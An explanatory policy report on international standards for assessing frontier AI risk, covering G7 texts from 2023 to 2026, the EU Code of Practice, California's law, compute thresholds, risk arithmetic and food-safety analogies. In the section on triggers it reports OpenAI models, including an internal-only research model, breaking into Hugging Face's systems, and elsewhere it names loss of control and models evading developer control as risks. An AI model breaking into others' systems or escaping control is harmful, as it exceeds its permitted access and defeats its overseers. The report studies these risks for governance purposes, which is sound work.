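# International standards for assessing AI risk: the G7's 2023 call and how such standards could be built

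## What the G7 asked for in 2023, and what it has done since

An international standard for assessing AI risk would set out an agreed way to work out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether it stays within an acceptable limit. In May 2023 the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), meeting in Hiroshima, encouraged international technical standards as one route to "trustworthy AI", but did not specifically ask for a standard on risk assessment. The G7 made that request in pieces over the next three and a half years, and by late 2026 its ministers had progressed to discussing how to make assessments comparable.

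The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Japan, Italy, the United Kingdom and Germany, and the European Union also takes part in its meetings. The Danish newspaper article *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026) reports that the group has no formal powers and exists mainly to coordinate policy and exchange views. It cannot pass laws and has no inspectors. It issues texts, which differ in how far they commit members. A leaders' communiqué or a ministers' declaration needs every member's consent, so its wording tends to be limited to what the most reluctant member will accept. A chair's statement is the host country's own account of a meeting and commits the others to less. The host sets the agenda and changes every year (Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025, France in 2026, the United States in 2027). The texts have practical effect only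 when someone else uses them: a ministry drafting a law, a company signing a commitment, or a standards body (an organisation such as ISO or IEC that drafts and adopts standards by a fixed procedure).

A hot tap in a hotel bathroom can illustrate most of the terms that recur in this subject. The hot water is a *hazard*, a possible source of harm, even if it never burns anyone. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so the same water is a smaller risk to an adult who knows the tap than to a toddler. In a *risk assessment*, the hotel identifies its hazards, estimates the risk from each (for the tap, based on how hot the water runs and who stays in the room), and compares the result with a limit. A *technical standard* is an agreed written specification of how to do, measure or describe something. For the tap, it might specify how long to run the water and where to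 hold the thermometer, so that two inspectors get the same reading in the same room. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

The tap also shows how an assessment can be correct and still mislead. Hotels store water hot partly to kill Legionella bacteria. Someone who assesses only the scalding risk will recommend turning the boiler down, which may make guests less safe.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Every step of assessing the risks of such a model is difficult. People disagree about which hazards to consider. The risks also depend on how the model is used, and the same model may answer customer complaints in one place and help in a biology laboratory in another. There is no generally trusted way to measure these risks and no agreed limit to compare the results with.

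### The texts of 2023

The G7's digital ministers took up the subject before the leaders did. They met at the end of April 2023 and, according to a summary by the Cabinet Office of Japan, stressed "interoperability" between AI governance frameworks that may differ between members, meaning that the work a company does to satisfy one country's rules should also help it satisfy another's. The ministers adopted an action plan to promote interoperability. They encouraged countries and companies to develop and adopt international technical standards, backed wide participation in the bodies that write them (including small firms, start-ups and academics), and planned workshops on tools for trustworthy AI. They also wanted to work more closely with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental research initiative.

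The G7 (2023) leaders' communiqué followed three weeks later, on 20 May. It is a very long document, and it covers AI governance in only part of paragraph 38, alongside the metaverse and quantum computing. The leaders observed that the governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace" with the technologies. They undertook to "encourage the development and adoption of international technical standards in standards development organizations" through transparent, fair, impartial and inclusive processes open to many kinds of participant.

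The call contains no method of risk assessment, and the paragraph it appears in doesn't use the word "risk". The leaders left "trustworthy" undefined, but they listed fairness, accountability, transparency, safety, privacy, and protection from online harassment as values for the digital economy, which gives some idea of the term's breadth. A standard for any of these would have answered the call. The communiqué does little more than permit standardised tests for dangerous capabilities.

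Two qualifications in the paragraph have mattered since. The leaders wanted standards "respectful of legally binding frameworks", so a voluntary standard could not be presented as a substitute for the European Union's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. They also recognised that "approaches and policy instruments" for reaching trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members", so the aim from the start was to connect different national systems rather than merge them.

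In the same paragraph, the G7 set up the Hiroshima Process for its work on advanced AI and gave ministers until the end of the year to discuss generative AI. The suggested topics were governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. Risk assessment was again not among them.

On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders published eleven guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. Both are voluntary. The first item in each is that developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, both before and after release. The code lists hazards that deserve attention, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It recommends testing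 by several methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In the tenth item, the leaders asked organisations to help develop technical standards and to use them where appropriate.

The code doesn't connect its first item to its tenth. A developer could comply with the first by testing in whatever way it liked, so two developers could both comply and produce results that can't be compared. The code sets no scale, no limit and no common format for results, although a voluntary reporting framework run by the OECD later supplied a questionnaire. This is normal for a code of conduct, but it meant that by the end of 2023 the G7 had agreed on a list of risks but not on how to measure any of them.

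### Growth in 2025, safety again in 2026

Under Canada's presidency in 2025, the G7 leaders' statement on AI focused on prosperity. CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* reports that in June they pledged to pursue economic growth and better public services while addressing social, environmental and ethical problems. The ministers' December declaration from Montreal (G7, 2025) also opened with "economic competitiveness and prosperity", and its Japanese version placed the AI passage under a heading about AI for growth. The ministers still wanted AI to be safe, responsible and trustworthy, but mainly as a condition for getting people to use it.

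The summit publication *G7 France* predicted that the French presidency would focus on improving AI safety and strengthening international governance, in contrast to the growth agenda of 2025. This shift was partly due to the change of host.

The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and acknowledged in the G7 (2026) declaration that AI systems may have design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and that malicious people may misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The list no longer includes nuclear weapons, which were in the 2023 code. Most importantly for anyone drafting a standard, the ministers said they would "initiate discussions" aimed at improving "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". The discussions were to include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced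 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes.

Comparability is a modest aim. Frameworks can differ, provided they measure the same thing and their results can be converted. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are comparable because a formula converts one into the other, but no formula will reconcile two inspectors' readings if one measures the water at the tap and the other measures it in the boiler. Whether today's AI risk frameworks measure the same thing is an empirical question, and the ministers did not assume an answer. They also did not call for a common framework or repeat the 2023 call for technical standards on AI. Their sentence on comparability ends with the hope of "promoting innovation and driving adoption of AI", which would have fit the language of Canada's G7 presidency.

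Two weeks later, access to the models became a diplomatic problem. Anthropic had launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. B.T. reported that the company then shut off access because the US government, citing security, demanded that foreigners be barred from using them. At the summit in Evian on 15 to 17 June, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to restore other countries' access. They also promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. AI companies also had ideas about who should write the rules.

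The fullest G7 text on frontier risk so far is the chair's statement that France issued after an online meeting of digital ministers on 20 October 2026. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reported it from the Japanese government's provisional translation, so the presidency's English wording may differ in detail. The statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first comes from the systems themselves: cybersecurity problems, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a system. The second is misuse, with the same examples as in May. Loss of control is new since the May declaration, where the closest term is "design flaws".

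Much of the rest repeats language from 2023. The ministers discussed what developers could do to identify, assess and mitigate risks at every stage, both before a model goes on the market and while it is there, which closely follows the first item of the code of conduct. They also saw a need for a coordinated and converging approach to understanding and identifying risks and incidents and sharing information about them, but they have not agreed on what level of risk is unacceptable.

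The statement points to existing organisations for the work. As 春夏冬 reported, it lists the International Network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Hiroshima reporting framework, and several standards bodies: ISO and IEC internationally, and ETSI and CEN-CENELEC in Europe. The October discussion covers both standards and risk assessment, a small step that closes a gap. The leaders had asked for standards in 2023 without mentioning risk assessment, and when the ministers asked for comparable risk assessments in May 2026, they did not mention standards for them.

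The presidency also suggested creating a high-level group. Four G7 channels now handle part of the problem: the digital working group, a working group of cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a cyber group under the foreign ministers. The new group would link them, including during serious, fast-moving incidents that involve all four. Ministers considered it as one of several options but did not decide. It would be much less ambitious than what Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had in mind a month earlier. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that he had been talking to counterparts about setting up an organisation to tackle AI safety.

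The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), dated 9 November, goes further than the G7 has. It commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, and to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. The G7's 2023 communiqué lacked these commitments, and the texts that all seven members accept are still vaguer than the declaration. Only two of the six governments that first signed the declaration, France and Canada, belong to the G7. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, but the United States, where all three have their headquarters, did not. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

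### Why governments want common standards, and why some people doubt them

Suppose two developers each report that their newest model gives a novice little help in making a pathogen. One had biologists work with the model for weeks, using specialised tools and extra training to draw out its best performance. The other ran a multiple-choice test in an afternoon. Because the same conclusion rests on such different tests, an official deciding whether a hospital network should use either model cannot tell which is safer. A shared method would at least make the two claims mean the same thing. This is the strongest argument for common standards, and it applies even to a government that doesn't want to regulate.

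A shared standard could also reduce the cost of testing. The same model goes on sale in many countries at once, and if each government tests it separately, each needs its own specialists, computing power and access to the model. Governments have begun to share this work in pairs. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, sets out plans for the two countries to exchange evaluation practice, explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards. But seven countries form 21 pairs, and each pair would have to agree separately on what a given test result means. With one standard, they could agree on this once, and countries with no testing institute could use the results too.

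Governments also worry that developers will seek out the weakest rules. If one country accepts a weak assessment, a developer can release its model there first, and any harm could spread to other countries. The French presidency made this point in October when it described the risks of frontier models as inherently global. But a voluntary standard does little on its own to prevent this, because developers can ignore it. It becomes a minimum only if laws, contracts or customers require it, and a G7 text cannot supply any of these.

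One worry is that agreement may come too early. A committee takes years to write a standard, while frontier models change in months. If the committee fixes a particular test, that test may no longer distinguish between models by the time the standard is published, and developers will go on passing it. The signatories of the Paris call asked for standards, tools and methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", but didn't explain how. One option is to standardise the parts that age slowly (vocabulary, what a report must disclose, how to document a test) and leave the tests replaceable. This would lose some of the comparability that makes a standard attractive. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much of the method two laboratories must share before their results are comparable, and drafters should want the answer before fixing the text.

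Large firms may also capture the process. They can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings, and a method that matches their existing practice requires no change from them but burdens smaller rivals. The G7 ministers showed some awareness of this in April 2023 when they backed including small firms and academics. But the large developers can hardly be excluded, because they have the models and much of the knowledge of how to test them. Governments may also have an interest in what the standards say. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) describes AI companies arriving at Evian to tell governments that frontier AI needs global rules, at a time when US strategic interests increasingly shape those rules.

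A parliament that writes an international standard into law gives up some sovereignty, because it lets a committee abroad decide part of what its citizens must put up with. A reasonable solution is for countries to share a way of measuring risk but set their own limits. That fits the comparability the ministers asked for in May and respects the leaders' remark in 2023 that approaches may vary. But it doesn't prevent a race to the weakest rule, because a country can still set a very lax limit. A government has to decide whether it cares more about setting its own limits or preventing that race. A shared method also doesn't help a government that cannot get access to the model, a problem every G7 member but one faced for some days in June 2026.

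Some governments would rather have fewer rules of any kind. Ministers of the G20, a larger group of major economies, met in North Carolina in September 2026 and called on countries to refrain from regulation that would hinder companies' technological innovation (Jiji Press, *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*, 2026). Their position is compatible in principle with the G7's call for standards, because a voluntary standard is not regulation and a company saves money if one assessment can satisfy several governments. Whether the two stay compatible will be clearer in 2027, when the United States takes over the G7 presidency and sets its agenda.

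None of the G7's texts settles what a standard must say. The drafters must decide which risks and systems to cover, how to estimate and measure those risks, who measures them, and how much risk is acceptable. They must then decide what developers have to report, who writes and revises the standard, and why anyone would follow it.

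## Deciding which risks and which AI systems a standard covers

The drafters of a standard first have to decide which risks and which AI systems it covers. Otherwise, two developers could follow the same method and still produce assessments that nobody can compare, because one tested whether its AI would help someone make bioweapons and the other whether it gave biased hiring advice, or because one tested a model on its own and the other a finished app.

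### The lists in use

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI) has one of the shortest lists. Providers of the most capable models can follow this code to show that they meet the EU AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
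- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also work out for themselves whether a model poses other "systemic" risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, concentration of power, and risks to privacy, the environment and non-human welfare. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older, simpler software, such as a CV filter, can also discriminate, so a developer could argue for leaving discrimination out.

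California's law on frontier AI is narrower. It covers "catastrophic" risks, which the National Law Review describes as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, which include expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control, but don't include manipulation. Illinois has since adopted a definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

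The words "single incident" can exclude large losses that are spread over many events. If fraudsters use a model to take $1,000 from each of two million people, the total loss is $2 billion, but on a natural reading these are two million small incidents.

Developers' own lists of risks resemble the Code's but differ in the details. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU and Californian requirements, has the same four headings. Under CBRN, OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for it. Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. Developers also change their lists. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its older Preparedness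 Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. A standard therefore needs to describe the scenarios under each heading. If it only names the headings, two developers could both report on "CBRN" after testing for different things.

The two best-known general frameworks have a much wider scope. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies to any AI system and covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI lists twelve risks, including access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful bias, data privacy, false statements that a model presents confidently, and environmental impact.

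ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and each organisation decides which objectives matter to it. An annex suggests objectives such as fairness, privacy, safety and security, but the standard has no required list of harms. This lets banks, hospitals and AI developers all use it, but two organisations can follow it and assess entirely different things.

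| Harm | EU Code | California's law | OpenAI's governance framework | NIST's framework and 2024 companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Always | Yes | Yes, mainly biological and chemical | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Always | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Always | Yes | Yes, tiers mostly exploratory | No separate category |
| Manipulation | Always | No | Exploratory | Partly, as information integrity |
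| Discrimination and privacy | If the developer finds a systemic risk | No | No category | Yes |
| Job losses | Not named, though "economic security" is | No | No category | Not named, though "economic opportunity" is |

### A short list or a long one

Supporters of a short list want to focus limited testing effort on the harms that would be hardest to reverse. In the United States, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues for a narrow scope. The drafters of the EU Code had a different reason for shortening their core list. Early drafts included infringements of fundamental rights, but the third draft moved them to a secondary list. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters argued that developers can't know everything their models will be used for, so the companies that build applications should answer for applications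 that infringe rights.

Human rights and civil society groups called this a downgrading. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European Commissioner responsible for technology, objected on legal grounds. It argued that the AI Act already names fundamental rights and society as a whole, and that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its developer must assess all such risks, regardless of severity.

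There is also a practical argument for the long list. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, considers risks such as bias that become relevant when many people use a model. If hundreds of recruitment tools run on one slightly biased model, each tool's maker may see a small problem in its own tests, and nobody will see the combined effect. People outside the frontier debate also tend to have other priorities. In *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, workshop participants named information authenticity, data security and reliability as three key areas for global standards, none of which is about weapons.

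The Code's drafters are right that discrimination is easier to assess in a particular use, since a model developer doesn't see the job applicants. But their argument works only if someone assesses that use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring among the "high-risk" uses that carry their own duties, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those duties. Some users of such systems will have to assess effects on fundamental rights only from 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Until then, part of the harm that the drafters left for others to assess has no compulsory assessment in the EU.

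Labour effects are the weakest candidate for a standard on assessing models. Job losses depend on how many firms adopt AI, what they pay for it and how governments respond, and no test of a single model can measure these things. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts labour-market disruption among the risks of general-purpose AI, but the economic assessment that G7 leaders requested at Evian is a better place to examine it.

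This favours a short compulsory list with shared tests, plus bias and privacy measurements for any model in wide use. Countries may find it hard to agree even on those measurements. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

### Model, product or use

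The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act explains that a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system under EU law. An agent that can browse the web and run programs is a system and usually contains a general-purpose model, so the EU's rules for AI systems and its rules for general-purpose models can both apply to it.

A single assessment of a model can serve every product built on it. This suits risks from dangerous knowledge, which is part of the model whichever product uses it, but the assessor has to guess which tools people will connect. Assessing a product means testing its actual tools, filters and monitoring, although the result may not hold for another product built on the same model. Assessing each use is the only way to find out who might be harmed and whether a person checks the output, but it is also the most expensive option, because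 one model can have thousands of uses.

For severe risks, the model is the sensible starting point, but a standard needs to define "model" because developers keep many versions of each one, with different tools, extra training and safeguards. The Code generally uses the word to cover all versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Otherwise, a developer could test the safer public version and say nothing about the one its own engineers use. In comparisons between two models, the Code uses "model" to mean a single version, because a score applies to only one version.

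### What brings a system into scope

No government can examine every model in depth, so there has to be a *trigger*, a test for whether the rules apply. The EU's main trigger is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk. The July 2026 amendments did not change this number. The Commission can change it without a new law, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

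California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives the legal definition of a "frontier model", which is narrower than the ordinary meaning: a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same figures. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to update California's definitions.

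A rough calculation shows how far apart the two regimes are. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

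6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but 36% of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was about this size. The developer would have to train the same model on nearly 42 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

The formula can mislead drafters because many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, activates 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, which are the ones the hardware computes with, gives 4.5 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25, nine times the EU threshold. The two regimes also describe total computation differently. The AI Act's recitals include computation used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition includes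 fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning, but does not mention synthetic data.

California's law has useful criteria for choosing a trigger. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the rules will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first criterion because developers have to plan and pay for a training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission, proposes that developers notify regulators when they commit the resources for pre-training. Compute is harder to verify. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised by Uuk, complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

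Capability is closer than compute to what people worry about. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, unlike its governance framework, doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. But a standard that used capability alone to decide which models must be tested would be circular, because someone would have to test a model to find out whether the standard covered it.

Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts and roughly indicates who can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded start-up may train a very capable model before it sells anything. The number of users is a suitable measure for bias and other harms that grow with reach, but nobody knows it before release. The EU uses several of these measures to back up its compute threshold. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Commission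 can also consider a model's parameters, data, benchmark results and reach. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

### How triggers fail

As training methods improve, smaller models catch up with larger ones. Reason Foundation estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 16 months. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 3.6 × 10^25 in about two years and 10^25 in about four and a half. California's threshold would then miss models as capable as those it covers now. Regulators can watch for this by giving some models below the threshold the same tests as those above it. If the smaller models score as well as models above the threshold did a year earlier, the threshold is out of date.

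Developers keep spending more on training, so a fixed threshold also covers a growing number of models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany want a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Bengio also supports revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption.

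Raising the compute threshold would exempt more ordinary models, but it would also miss more capable models that were trained efficiently. Which mistake matters more depends on the risk. If the aim is to study the newest models, the threshold should rise with the frontier. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the best models. For that risk, the standard should keep covering models with that ability, and the compute threshold used to identify them should probably fall.

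Developers can also move computation from training to use. Many models now do better on hard problems when they generate a long chain of reasoning first. The 400-billion-parameter model above needs roughly 8 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, so a million tokens of reasoning on a single problem would take about 8 × 10^17. That is a tiny fraction of its training compute, and neither threshold includes it. If a model's score on a dangerous task climbs steeply as testers allow more reasoning, that is a warning sign. Under the Code, testers are expected to vary this allowance, but only for models already in scope.

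A standard triggered by a model's release misses models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Whether the European Union's AI Act covers such models is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings that would bring internal use within the Act. It also discusses the objections, of which the exception for scientific research is especially complex.

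California requires large developers to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This seems the better approach for a standard, because outsiders may otherwise learn about an internal model only after an incident.

Anyone can copy a model with downloadable weights (the trained parameters), remove its safeguards with a little extra training, and run it on a computer the developer can't see. Monitoring after release, which OpenAI favours for manipulation risks, doesn't work in that case. Revenue and user counts can also mislead, since a developer may earn little from a model that millions run. The person who removes the safeguards may use far too little compute to count as a frontier developer in California. An assessor therefore has to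 consider, before release, what the model could do without its safeguards and with tools that other people might add.

No single number can handle all of this, so a standard would work better in two stages. It could first require developers to notify an authority before training any model above a fairly low compute threshold, and to run a short set of tests before anyone inside or outside the company uses the model. If the results were close to those of models already known to be dangerous, the model would then need a full assessment, regardless of its compute or its developer's revenue. The Code already applies a similar idea in reverse, letting a developer skip parts of the process if a new model scores no higher than an accepted one on lightweight benchmarks and nothing else suggests greater risk. An authority would still need the power to have models below the threshold assessed, and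 the short tests would need to be replaced often.

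## Turning a danger into an estimate of risk

Suppose a full assessment finds that an AI model is good at breaking into company networks. This ability is a hazard, but the assessor can't yet say how many more companies will lose money, or how much. To estimate that risk, the assessor has to write down the steps by which the ability would lead to harm and estimate how often each would succeed with and without the model.

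### The arithmetic

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from one hazard to one concrete harm. A very simple chain for an attack on a company has three steps: the attacker gets into the network (say, a 50% chance), reaches the important machines (40%) and does enough damage to cause a large loss (10%). Each figure assumes that any earlier steps succeeded. All three steps must succeed, so the assessor multiplies the figures and gets a 2% chance that the attack succeeds. If an AI model raises the last figure to 15%, the overall chance rises to 3%.

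Alternative routes need a different formula. If an attacker can get in through a fake email or a software flaw, and each works 30% of the time independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%. Blocking one route lowers that chance to 30%.

The rest of the example is also invented. Criminals attack a certain kind of company 200 times a year, and each successful attack costs $5 million. Without the AI model, 2% of attacks succeed, so 4 attacks a year cause $20 million in losses. Then 30% of the attackers start using the model, and their success rate rises to 3%.

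extra loss = attacks × share using the model × rise in success rate × loss per success

= 200 × 0.30 × 0.01 × $5 million = $3 million a year

That is 0.6 extra successes a year. The answer moves a lot when the inputs change, one at a time:

| Change to the example | Extra successes a year | Extra loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | $3 million |
| 10% of attackers use the model | 0.2 | $1 million |
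| 60% of attackers use it | 1.2 | $6 million |
| Success rises only to 2.5% | 0.3 | $1.5 million |
| Success rises to 6% | 2.4 | $12 million |
| Each success costs $1 million | 0.6 | $0.6 million |
| Each success costs $20 million | 0.6 | $12 million |
| The model also brings 100 new attacks, all using it | 3.6 | $18 million |
| Defenders use the model too, and every attack's success rate falls by half a percentage point | −0.4 | −$2 million |

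With usage, success and cost all at their low values, the extra loss is $0.1 million. With all three at their high values, it is $96 million, almost a thousand times as much. The last two rows are more worrying for someone drafting a standard, because they depend on what the assessor decides to count. An assessor who ignores new attackers gets $3 million, while one who counts them gets $18 million, and one who includes defenders may conclude that the model reduces losses. Unless the standard specifies what to include, two competent assessors with the same evidence can disagree about whether the risk went up.

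The standard also has to define "without the model". Suppose attackers already use an older AI model that gets them to 2.8%. The new one then adds only 0.2 percentage points, or $0.6 million a year. Each model in a long series could look harmless by this measure while total losses kept rising. Developers don't agree on the comparison. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI comparing a model's biological help with the tools of 2021, while OpenAI's cyber threshold has no stated baseline. A fixed baseline year would reveal the gradual rise, although the baseline gets harder to estimate as time passes.

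Such arguments are hard to settle afterwards from incident records. The number of successful attacks varies by chance, so if the average is 4 a year, a single year could easily bring 2 or 6. Even if everyone knew the old average exactly and nothing else changed, it would take about fifty years of records to show with the usual statistical confidence that the average had risen from 4 to 4.6.

### How food regulators do it

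Food safety has had an international system for this kind of estimate for decades. In 1956, the UN's food and health agencies set up the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, whose scientists assess additives. In 1963, the same agencies founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body of governments that uses the scientists' advice to adopt international food standards.

An assessment has four steps. Take a new sweetener.

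1. *Hazard identification* asks what harm the substance could do. Animals that eat a lot of it might lose weight, for example.
2. *Hazard characterisation* asks how the harm depends on the dose. Suppose the highest dose with no harmful effect in animals is 500 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. Assessors divide it by a safety factor, usually 100: a factor of 10 in case humans are more sensitive than the animals, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The result, 5 mg per kilogram, is the *acceptable daily intake*, which a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk.
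3. *Exposure assessment* asks how much people actually consume. At 5 mg per kilogram, an adult weighing 60 kg can have 300 mg a day and a child weighing 20 kg can have 100 mg. If a can of drink contains 40 mg, that is seven and a half cans for the adult and two and a half for the child.
4. *Risk characterisation* puts these together. If some children drink three cans a day, the scientists report that they exceed the acceptable intake, by how much, and how sure the evidence is.

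Food regulators set an acceptable intake without calculating the probability of harm, which is the number AI assessors are trying to find. Nobody knows how many of the children who drink three cans will be harmed, and quite possibly none will, because the factor of 100 leaves a wide margin.

The EU's limit for saccharin was 5 mg per kilogram from 1995 until 2024, when the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) raised it to 9, according to EFSA's *Saccharin*. The old limit rested on bladder tumours in rats, an effect that scientists no longer think occurs in humans, according to EFSA's *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts*. The panel's full opinion, published under the same title in 2024, derived the new limit from weight loss in animals. It also switched units. The old 5 mg referred to saccharin's sodium salt and corresponds to 3.8 mg in the new units, so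 the limit more than doubled. Countries still disagree, even though saccharin is well studied and the field has an agreed method. A table from IAFNS, a food science organisation, gives 5 mg for the FAO/WHO committee and Canada but 15 mg for the United States.

### Scientists assess, governments decide

The Codex Alimentarius Commission requires a "functional separation" between assessing a risk and managing it, to protect the scientific integrity of the assessment, avoid confusion over who does what, and reduce conflicts of interest. Scientists estimate what happens at a given intake of the sweetener, and governments decide whether to allow it and in which foods. The Commission's *Working principles for risk analysis for food safety for application by governments* (2020) is less strict, calling for separation "to the degree practicable", presumably because a small country may have only a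 few food toxicologists.

The two groups still talk. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Draft Risk Analysis Principles*, the governments' committee on additives explains why it wants a substance assessed and can send the scientists a range of options to consider. Both groups also have a part in some choices. Whether to divide by 100 or by 1,000 depends partly on biology and partly on how cautious to be, and Codex asks governments to settle such policies before the assessment starts.

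Separating the people who assess a risk from those who decide whether to accept it is probably the most useful practice to adopt for AI. At present, a developer's own staff may choose the inputs, calculate the risk and recommend the release. In the invented example, someone under pressure to launch could lower the share of attackers using the model from 30% to 10%, and the estimated loss would fall from $3 million to $1 million without anyone lying. A standard could require the decision-makers to set the baseline, the limit and the treatment of defenders in advance, and the assessors to sign off their inputs before anyone sees how the total compares with the limit. This would work even within one company, although outsiders would have less reason to trust it.

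The four steps also carry over broadly, with access to the AI model taking the place of exposure. The problem is the second step, relating dose to harm, because AI has no dose. A model that scores twice as high on a hacking test isn't twice as harmful, and assessors can't use animal tests to find a level with no effect and then divide it by 100 to set a safe limit.

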